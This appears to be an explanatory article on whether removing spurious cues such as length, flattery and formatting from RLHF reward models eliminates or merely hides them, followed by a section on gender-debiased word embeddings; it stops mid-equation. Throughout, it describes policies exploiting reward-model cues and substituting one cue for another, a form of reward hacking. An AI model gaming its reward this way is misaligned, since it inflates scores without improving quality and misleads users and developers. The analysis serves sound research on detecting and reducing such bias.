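# Does removing known spurious cues from reward models eliminate them or merely hide them?

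## What a reward model is and what it means to remove a cue from it

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. People can't grade every response a language model produces during training, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of human comparisons between responses and use its scores instead. Reward models became common through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

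Reward models often score an answer higher because it is long, flattering or confident in tone. A spurious cue is a feature like these that changes a response's reward without changing its quality. Debiasing is any change to data, training, activations or scores that is meant to stop a reward model from rewarding a named cue. Developers who debias a reward model tend to report that the cue is no longer associated with reward. That report can be accurate while the cue still has an effect, because of how the model computes the score and how people use it.

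### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from pairs. A labeler, who may be a person or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This yields choices and no grades, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

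P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the labeler picks the first response. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. If the labeler picked the first response, this pair contributes a loss of 0.20. If the labeler picked the other one, it contributes 1.70, and training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually reverses their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 7 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

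The score comes from a language model with a linear head added. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developer passes the model's final hidden state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) through this head. The hidden state h is a long list of numbers, the model's internal summary of everything it has read up to that point. The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = w · h, apart from a possible constant term. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this as the standard method, in which training and scoring both discard the outputs at all earlier tokens.

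Researchers can examine that hidden state with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a probe for response length from grade-school math problems. They collected concise correct solutions, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. They averaged the hidden states of each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to unit length to get a direction p. The product p · h indicates how verbose a response is.

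Suppose a change in length alone shifts the hidden state by δ. If δ is nonzero in some regular way, a suitable probe can detect it, so the model encodes length. Because the head is linear, the reward changes by w · δ, which can be zero even when δ is not. In that case, the model encodes length, but its reward doesn't depend on it.

### What developers do with the score

The policy is the language model whose responses the developer selects or trains to score highly. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This does not change the policy, as Lambert stresses. The reward model still has a lot of influence over what the user sees, because the developer keeps the response with the most of whatever the reward model favors, including padding.

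Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It starts from a reference policy, usually a model that already follows instructions, and looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes to it, and E the average over both. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses π writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π comes to write things that the reference policy would rarely have written. The number β is the price of that drift. Without the penalty the policy could wander off into text that the reward model has never seen and happens to score highly.

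This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

At the theoretical optimum, each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Small biases can therefore have large effects. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, uses a penalty coefficient β of 0.04. With that coefficient, a cue worth a tenth of a point multiplies the relative odds of a response by e^2.5, or about twelve. Actual training stops well short of the optimum but moves in that direction. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

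### Why length gets in, and why it is an awkward case

The training loss uses preference labels and no separate measure of quality, so a reward model can lower the loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Length is one such feature. In the 14 commonly used preference datasets that *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examines, chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones. Lambert suggests that a long answer can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone who judges it quickly. Annotators may associate length with quality without noticing, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025).

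Labels need not favor a cue strongly for a reward model to learn it. Singhal and colleagues found that the rule "the longer answer wins" reproduced the labels for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue). A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimize its loss on WebGPT by scoring the longer answer just 0.23 points higher.

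The trained reward models relied on length much more than that. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). WebGPT's labels had the weakest bias toward longer answers, but its reward model had the strongest correlation. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. The models never became confident about most pairs. On the pairs where they did, the longer response was usually the right answer, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the longer response. Reward models seem to rely on length when they fail to learn anything harder. That would also explain why the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often.

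More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many there are. When good answers also tend to be long, a function that rewards thoroughness and one that rewards word count make nearly the same predictions.

The policy then learns the same preference. When Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against the WebGPT reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a longer target length. This policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained on the reward model. The judges were language models simulating human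 annotators, and the researchers warn that they may also favor longer answers.

Sometimes the longer answer is better, so the remedy is not as simple as making the reward independent of length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) controls for length because a longer summary can cover more, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the reader values brevity. For one of the models in that study, rated quality rose by an estimated 0.68 points on a seven-point scale for every 100 extra characters. Users also ask for detail outright. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won 57% of comparisons on the technical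 questions and 48% on WebGPT, so extra length seems to have helped only on the technical questions.

How much length affects labelers' ratings depends partly on what they think they are judging. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a length budget equal to its actual length, and to say which summary used its budget better. With this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on rated quality. The project also capped summary length, so the instruction may not be the only reason.

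Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if knowing it does not change the expected true quality of a response once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Length, the best-known spurious cue, is generally only partly spurious by this definition, because it correlates with hedging and flattery but also contributes to quality through comprehensiveness. Fein and colleagues choose a narrower target, which seems the right one. They want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same, and they explicitly do not ask for rewards that are neutral about length overall. By this standard, a reward model can also err by penalizing length. Several recent models, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, picked the correct math solution over an incorrect one less often when the correct one was wordy.

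### Four claims in one word

A developer who writes that a cue "was removed" may be making any of four claims.

1. The cue is no longer encoded. No probe of a stated kind can read it from the reward model's activations.
2. The cue is no longer used. Changing it alone, with the rest of the response held fixed, leaves the reward where it was.
3. The cue no longer correlates with reward on the audit set, the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which the developer measures debiasing.
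4. An optimized policy no longer exploits the cue or a replacement for it. This is a claim about the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses that a policy produces after optimization against the reward.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the score depends only on the hidden state, the reward model cannot use a cue that is absent from that state. But a probe may miss a cue because the probe is too weak, and some debiasing methods adjust the final score without changing the hidden state. A cue can also be encoded in the hidden state without affecting the score, as the product w · δ showed. Even if the reward no longer depends on length at all, it may still increase with confidence, which the policy can exploit instead.

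The correlation on the audit set is the easiest of these to measure, and it can disappear while the others remain. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for every 100 words and 1 point for every confident phrase, and the audit set holds four equally good responses to one prompt. The long responses hedge more, as careful answers often do.

| Response | Words | Confident phrases | Score before | Score after |
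|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 300 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Before debiasing, the short responses average 5 points and the long ones 7. The developer fits a straight line, finds that scores rise by 1 point per 100 words, and subtracts 1 point per 100 words from every score. Both groups now average 4, and the correlation between length and reward on the audit set is exactly zero.

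But the subtraction happened after the hidden state was computed, so any probe that could detect length before still can. Length also still affects the reward. Responses A and D contain the same number of confident phrases and differ only in length, but D is 200 words longer and scores 2 points higher. Length actually added 2 points per 100 words. The fitted line showed only 1 point per 100 words because the long responses also lost points for hedging.

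A policy can depart from the audit set's pattern by writing 300 words with four confident phrases, a combination that the audit set lacks. This response scores 7 points, while no audited response scores more than 5. With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response relative to A by e^4, or about 55. If the reference policy wrote it one fiftieth as often as A, the optimized policy writes it slightly more often than A, with no improvement in quality.

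A more careful developer would have fitted length and confidence together and found the full 2 points. Lamparth and colleagues analyze this version and prove that subtracting the fitted term brings the reward's measured reliance on the targeted feature to zero on the audit set and leaves its reliance on every other listed feature unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this zero for any reward model, so it is weak evidence of success. In the example, the score would no longer depend on length, but each confident phrase would still earn its point. Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar in an actual training run, where a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate.

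A cue is hidden when it no longer correlates with reward on the audit set, but the reward model still encodes it, still uses it, or an optimized policy can still exploit it, directly or through a replacement cue. A cue that is only encoded may do no harm, and a reward model must encode length to some extent to tell whether a response kept to the fifty words the user asked for. A cue that the model still uses is more serious because a policy can exploit it to increase its reward.

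## How length, flattery and other known cues are taken out

A developer can try to remove a known cue by changing the training pairs, the training loss, the activations that produce the score, or the score itself. This choice limits which of the four claims the method could support, even if it worked perfectly. For instance, subtracting something from a finished score cannot change what the model encodes. Developers also often test a different claim from the one their method targets.

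Most of those tests come from a small set. RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The usual test for policies is AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges a policy's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate statistically corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The policies are often trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the reward model labels pairs of responses and the policy trains directly on those labels, without reinforcement learning.

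### Changing the comparisons

The simplest change to the data is to rebalance it. The developer selects pairs of answers so that, for a given gap in length, the longer answer is preferred about as often as the shorter one. This works only for cues the developer has thought of and can measure.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to remove the effect of cues that nobody has listed. They divide the causes of a preference label into a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response fits its prompt, and an artifact, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, which depends on the responses alone. When signal and artifact are perfectly correlated, ordinary training data cannot show whether the artifact matters, so Liu and colleagues add responses from other prompts. They combine each prompt's own two responses with four from two other prompts, which yields 14 new pairs.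 Eight of these pair an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and they label the on-topic response the winner regardless of the length or format of either. The remaining six pair two off-topic responses, and they label these as ties.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's labels reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 7.27 to 8.31. All three measures of quality can improve even if a cue still has some effect.

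Liu and colleagues also prove that training on the enlarged data leaves no causal link from artifact to label. The proof covers only artifacts that act independently of the prompt, so it does not rule out a reward model that gives a large bonus for being on topic and a further bonus for length to on-topic responses only. Such a model would rank the eight mixed pairs correctly and score the six tied pairs equally, but it would still favor length in the original pairs, where the bias came from.

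In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had a language model rewrite the responses. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, by adding or pruning filler, while others kept the length but worsened the content, for example by dropping details. A reference reward model then scored the originals and the rewrites. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the length-only rewrites reversed the reward model's choice within that pair, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).

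For each such pair, they trimmed the winner, A, to the length of the loser, B, and trained the reward model to prefer B. They also added pairs in which A is preferred to a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The relabeling assumes, as they state, that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content. If the reference model preferred B because B sounded more confident, the new label would train the reward model to favor responses that sound confident.

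Their main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models, and kept only pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Fine-tuning on the new data raised a reward model's accuracy on these pairs from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what random guessing would achieve. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also near chance, while its accuracy on the chat portion fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Taken alone, these figures could come from a model that had stopped favoring length and had little other basis for choosing between answers.

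The policy results are much better than the benchmark results. After reinforcement learning against the new reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the old one. The plain win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, with answers little more than half as long. A reward model that guessed at random is very unlikely to have produced these gains, so the new one had probably learned something useful that the benchmarks didn't measure.

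The flip test changes only length, so it gives direct evidence of whether a model uses length, but Kim and colleagues apply it to the reference model to choose training pairs. For the finished models, they report accuracy on fixed sets and the quality and length of the policy's answers. These results bear on the audit-set claim and, for length only, on the claim about policies.

### Changing the training loss

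Early methods split the reward in two. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) uses a product of experts, in which one component accounts for length, another accounts for everything else, and their summed scores are fitted to the labels. The name comes from the fact that adding two scores multiplies the corresponding odds. The developer then discards the length component, which is supposed to have absorbed the bias. *ODIN* (2024) puts two linear heads on one reward model, trains them to separate length from quality, and discards the length head before reinforcement learning.

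Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on this design and add three penalties to the usual loss (the first two share one weight, and the third has its own):

|ρ(r_q, L)| − ρ(r_l, L) + |w_q · w_l|

Here r_q and r_l are the quality and length scores, L is the number of tokens in the response, ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and w_q and w_l are the weights of the two heads. The first term pushes the correlation between quality score and length toward zero, the second makes the length score track length, and the third keeps the two sets of weights at right angles.

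Even if all three terms reach their optimum, the hidden state still encodes length, because the length head has to predict length from the same hidden state that the quality head uses. The right angle also does not guarantee that length won't affect the quality score. That would require w_q to be at right angles to δ, the shift that a change in length causes in the hidden state.

What Bu and colleagues add to the older design is a third head, which reads the prompt and decides how much length should count. The final reward is

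r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + g(x) · r_l(x, y),

where g(x) can be large for a request for a detailed explanation and near zero for a factual question. They call the method adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). They compared it with a standard reward model, with rebalanced data and with ODIN on WebGPT, the set of long answers with human labels:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of length and reward | Errors where the shorter answer won | Errors where the longer answer won |
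|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Rebalancing and ODIN both removed nearly all of the correlation between reward and length, and both made the reward model less accurate. Bu and colleagues conclude that removing it uniformly makes the model worse on prompts where people want longer answers. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they classify a pair as length-sensitive whenever the longer answer won, whatever the prompt asked for. A model that always preferred the longer answer would make no errors on such pairs, so some increase in errors is expected when that preference is removed.

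The policies trained on these reward models give better support. Bu and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a policy trained on the standard reward model. On length-sensitive data, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%, while on the rest it won 30% and lost 22%. The ALBM policy won more than it lost on both, 40% to 30% and 34% to 26%. A preference for long answers cannot explain the ALBM policy's wins, because its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens against the standard policy's 261. ALBM's advantage over the standard reward model was less consistent in other tests. On technical questions and with two other base models, it was more accurate than both older methods but slightly less accurate than the standard model.

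Bu and colleagues also tested whether the reward models use length. They measured accuracy after lengthening the chosen response and shortening the rejected one, then after doing the reverse, and took the difference. For the standard model, the difference was large in every category of forum question they tried. For ALBM, which is designed to keep some dependence on length, the difference was larger in categories where human ratings rise with length, as intended.

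A correlation penalty has a further weakness, in that it only sees straight-line relations. If rewards rise with length up to 200 words and fall after that, the correlation can be zero while length still matters a good deal. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalize mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when one quantity reveals nothing at all about the other. Their method, DIR, maximizes

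I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b),

where b is the cue, for example which of the two responses is longer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term leads back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Nobody can compute the second exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues bound it. The predicted preference depends on the responses only through the hidden states, so it can't carry more information about b than they do. A small two-layer classifier q tries to predict b from the difference h between the two hidden states, and the penalty is the average over pairs i in the batch of

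log q(b_i | h_i) − (average over j of log q(b_j | h_i)).

The penalty is zero if the classifier gives a pair's true label no more probability than it gives labels taken at random from other pairs. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model.

This effectively puts a probe inside the training loop, making DIR one of the few methods that target what the reward model encodes. But the bound depends on the classifier, so training does not penalize information that the two-layer network fails to find. InfoRM, a related method from 2024, compresses the whole hidden state without targeting a specific cue. Li and colleagues object that it therefore cannot guarantee that a particular cue is removed.

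DIR almost eliminated formatting bias but reduced length bias only modestly. The correlation between length and reward on the RM-Bench benchmark fell from 0.533 to 0.468, which was the lowest among the methods compared but still most of the original correlation. To test formatting, a standard reward model was trained on data with a deliberate formatting bias. It preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is neutral. Deleting the biased training examples reduced the formatting bias about as well, but it lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench, while DIR raised accuracy on three of them.

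To test flattery, Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data, more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then added it to the rejected responses in a test set. At the highest level of contamination, the standard model ranked 79.7% of those pairs correctly, and DIR ranked 86.2% correctly. The formatting and flattery tests come close to measuring whether a model uses a cue, because they change the cue and record how the model ranks the responses.

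One experiment used DIR to target length and flattery together. With a moderate share of planted phrases, the correlation with length was 0.48 for the standard model, 0.42 when DIR targeted length alone and 0.44 when it targeted both. Accuracy on the flattery test was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% when DIR targeted flattery alone and 84.4% when it targeted both. Targeting both cues reduced each one less than targeting it alone, but the joint model still did better than the standard model on both measures.

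Reinforcement learning against the length-debiased reward model also improved the policy, raising its average score over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following from 62.8 to 66.2. Training against an ordinary reward model raised it to 63.3. The answers from the policy trained with the debiased model were shorter too.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that two kinds of hidden variables generate every text. Spurious variables depend on a measured cue S, and clean variables are independent of it. They prove that, with enough data, a model can recover the clean variables up to a reversible re-encoding. The theorem requires that the hidden variables map reversibly onto texts, and that changing S changes the probability of any event involving the spurious variables. A reward model that receives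 only the clean variables cannot use the cue, because the cue is absent from its input.

The method overcorrects by design, because its strict definition of clean excludes qualities that tend to vary with the cue S. If S is length, thoroughness would count as spurious because it tends to rise with length, and the method would discard it along with the padding.

A second theorem uses differences between labelers instead of a measured cue. It holds only if every labeler responds to all the clean variables and no spurious variable influences every labeler. Length may be a spurious factor that all labelers share, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that such a factor would look exactly like a real one.

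The method trains an encoder with a three-part loss. One part rewards accurate reconstruction of the text, one keeps the hidden variables close to a learned distribution that depends on S, and one penalizes statistical dependence between the clean variables and S. On synthetic data, where the true variables are known, the recovered variables matched them with an R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect).

In the flattery test, the planted phrase usually accompanied the right answer in the training data, and the test data varied how often it did so. The lowest accuracy at any setting was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard model. In a similar test, where words about color or size accompanied positive or negative shoe reviews, the lowest accuracies were 60% and 31%. The models were small, and the experiments did not train a policy. The results show that the reward model relied less on an association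 that had stopped holding. This is stronger evidence than a zero correlation on one audit set, but it gives little indication of what an optimizer would find.

### Correcting the score

A length penalty needs no training. It usually subtracts 0.001 points per character from every reward. But reward scales vary between models, so a constant that is too small for one can be too large for another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had two reward models choose between responses from the same policy. Without a penalty, one model chose the longer response 55% of the time and the other 63%. With the penalty, those rates fell to 26% and 41%, so both models now favored shorter responses.

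Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the penalty from the rewards themselves. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true part and a bias that depends only on length c. In the simplest version, they compute m(c), the average reward of all responses whose length is within some distance d of c, and correct the difference between two rewards as follows:

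corrected difference = (r₁ − r₂) − (m(c₁) − m(c₂)).

This is the same as subtracting its local average from each reward. Take five made-up responses and set d to 150 words.

| Response | Words | Reward | Responses within 150 words | Local average | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | A, B | 2 | −1 |
| B | 200 | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| C | 300 | 2 | B, C, D | 3 | −1 |
| D | 400 | 4 | C, D, E | 4 | 0 |
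| E | 500 | 6 | D, E | 5 | 1 |

E originally scored 3 points more than B. Their local averages also differ by 3, so the two are now tied. D originally scored 1 point more than B and now scores 1 point less. The correlation between length and reward falls from 0.90 to 0.47. It doesn't reach zero, partly because A has only a longer neighbor and E only a shorter one, so the averages understate how steeply rewards rise with length. Huang and colleagues prefer a version that fits a straight line to the nearby points, giving closer points more weight and outliers less.

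The calibration gives the same result whether E is B with 300 words of padding or answers a part of the question that B skips, so it can't show whether E deserved its lead. It relies on Huang and colleagues' assumption that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average. They also assume that the bias changes smoothly with length and that there are plenty of responses at every length. A response with no others near its length would be its own local average and get a reward of zero, however good it was.

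In Huang and colleagues' own tests, calibration raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. They also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, and calibration brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and of human voters. With DPO, length-controlled win rates improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Calibrating 300,000 rewards takes 30 seconds on one processor. The method also changes strongly biased reward models much more than others, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

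Shinoda and colleagues show where the equal-quality assumption can reduce accuracy. When they calibrated a reward model called FsfairX, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. On RM-Bench, calibration replaced one kind of error with another. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard part, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part, where the better response does. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed at 71.3%.

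*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also estimates how reward depends on length, but then retrains the reward model instead of correcting its scores. Its method, FiMi-RM, starts from an ordinary, biased reward model. A small network receives only the length of a response, encoded as 32 sine and cosine values, and learns to output a number that correlates with the reward as strongly as possible. The reward model then trains on the usual loss plus the absolute correlation between its rewards and that network's output. Training alternates between the two every eight steps, so that the small network can adapt when the reward model starts to depend on length in a new way. The fitted curve was nearly linear below about 100 tokens and much flatter above that, so a penalty with one constant rate would not match it.

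If the small network could fit any curve, and the reward were uncorrelated with every such curve, the average reward would be the same at every length. This is a stronger condition than zero straight-line correlation, but it is still the audit-set claim, because hedging in long responses can mask length's effect on the average reward, as in the earlier example with four responses.

On a held-out set of human preferences, the retrained model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people preferred the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues that accuracy fell on the first group because the model lost a shortcut, and the downstream results support this. Best-of-N selection with eight samples had a length-controlled win rate of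 72.6% with the retrained model and 68.3% with the biased one. With DPO, the rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. Win rates without length control improved in both cases, as did scores on separate tests of conversation and instruction-following.

### Editing the activations

The simplest edit is a projection. The developer takes a direction p along which the hidden state h changes with length, such as the one Fein and colleagues built, and replaces h with h − (p · h)p. If the reward head is linear with weights w, this lowers the score by (w · p)(p · h), which amounts to a length penalty whose rate comes from the model's weights.

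Shinoda and colleagues act earlier in the network and on five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. They run 500 examples through the reward model and record the activation of every neuron after the last token. For each cue they pick the neurons whose activations correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively. When the model later scores a response, they replace the activations of those neurons with their median values. In the notation of causal inference, they compare

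r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

instead of letting the activations m differ between the two responses. The edit touches 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in FsfairX. Most neurons that track a cue are in the early layers.

The selected neurons can no longer pass the cue on, but the score can still depend on it through the other neurons, which keep their values. The edit had correspondingly small effects on the reward models. When the better response was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while length calibration raised it to 86.0%. Unlike calibration, though, the edit did not reduce accuracy when the better response was longer. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell slightly for both models, and Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different cues interfere with each other.

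They then trained two language models with DPO on labels from each version of each reward model. The edit improved the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of language model and reward model, and the plain win rate in three. In all four, a fixed length penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the edit but a lower plain win rate than the unedited reward model. The edit hardly shortened the answers, so it did not remove the language models' preference for length.

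Shinoda and colleagues counted all five cues in the answers of one of the trained policies, which makes this the most direct test in these studies of what a policy does with other cues. With labels from the unmodified GRM, the policy wrote 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. With the length penalty, its answers were 22% shorter and averaged 0.66 exclamation marks. Length calibration also shortened the answers and raised the figure to 0.62, while the edit left it at 0.49. The counts are small and the differences could be noise, but the start of bias substitution would look like this.

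## Why a debiased word embedding can still carry the bias

In 2016, researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings by projecting the gender cue out of the vectors. By 2019, others had shown that much of the bias remained. The failure is easier to understand in word embeddings than in reward models because word embeddings are much simpler.

A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If all vectors have length 1, the similarity of two words is the dot product w · v, which is 1 when the vectors are identical. Differences between vectors also carry meaning, so "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found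 that in an embedding trained on Google News, "computer programmer" minus "man" is similarly close to "homemaker" minus "woman".

### Two methods that target the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The gender direction, g, is the single direction that best accounts for the ten differences. They measured the bias of a word with vector w by its projection, w · g. For 327 occupations, the average absolute projection was 0.08.

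Their method first neutralizes every word that is not gendered by definition, by subtracting its projection and scaling the result back to length 1:

w ← (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖.

It then equalizes pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, so that the two vectors differ only along g, where their components are equal and opposite.

After the first step, w · g is zero for every neutralized word. After the second, the two words of a pair differ only along g, so each neutralized word is equally similar to both. For example, "babysit" ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". The algebra guarantees this for any embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues also define an indirect bias, the share of the similarity between two neutral words that is due to g. This also becomes zero, because neither word still has a component along g.

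They did run a test whose result the algebra did not determine. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. But the analogies were still built from she–he, which is very nearly the direction the method had removed.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, train a new embedding instead of editing a finished one. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender and adds two terms to the loss of GloVe, a standard embedding algorithm. One term pushes male words and female words apart in the reserved coordinate. The other is the sum, over all neutral words, of

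(v_g · w_a)²,

where w_a is the rest of the vector and v_g is the average difference between male and female words in those remaining coordinates. This term is zero only when every neutral word is at right angles to v_g, so GN-GloVe also trains toward a zero on a gender direction. It does not get there, presumably because the terms of the loss compete. The average projection of occupations onto he–she was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe and 0.052 for GN-GloVe. It was 0.019 for the projection method, whose exact guarantee covers only the words and pairs on its lists.

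### Recovering the bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both embeddings for remaining bias without relying on the gender direction to measure it. They labeled each word as male- or female-biased by its projection in the original embedding, left out words gendered by definition, and checked whether the label could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

The first experiment used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without access to the labels. If the bias were gone, the groups would match the labels about half the time.

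The second experiment measured the share of each word's nearest neighbors that had been male-biased before debiasing. It then correlated this share with the word's own original bias, first for the whole vocabulary and then for a list of professions.

The third used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how similar male and female names are to two sets of words, such as career words and family words. In both debiased embeddings, men's names were still significantly closer to career, math and science words, and women's names to family and arts words. The largest of the six p-values was 0.0467. Gonen and Goldberg give no figures from before debiasing, but *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the size of each association before and after, on a scale with a maximum of 2.

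In the last experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier to predict the old label from the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly biased words, then tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | Projection method, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbors, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
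| Correlation with neighbors, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Association, career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Association, math and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Association, science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from ordinary GloVe. Gender can be recovered from more than the one coordinate where GN-GloVe deliberately keeps it. When Wang and colleagues dropped that coordinate, the clusters still matched the labels 99.7% of the time.

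Their other clustering results differ considerably from Gonen and Goldberg's. They got 74.3% for the projection method on the Google News embedding, but only 62.1% on GloVe. How much bias remains therefore depends on the embedding, and probably on which words the test leaves out. All these figures are above chance, though some only slightly.

### Why words stay with their old neighbors

The similarity of two words splits into a part along the gender direction and a part that has nothing to do with it:

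w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥,

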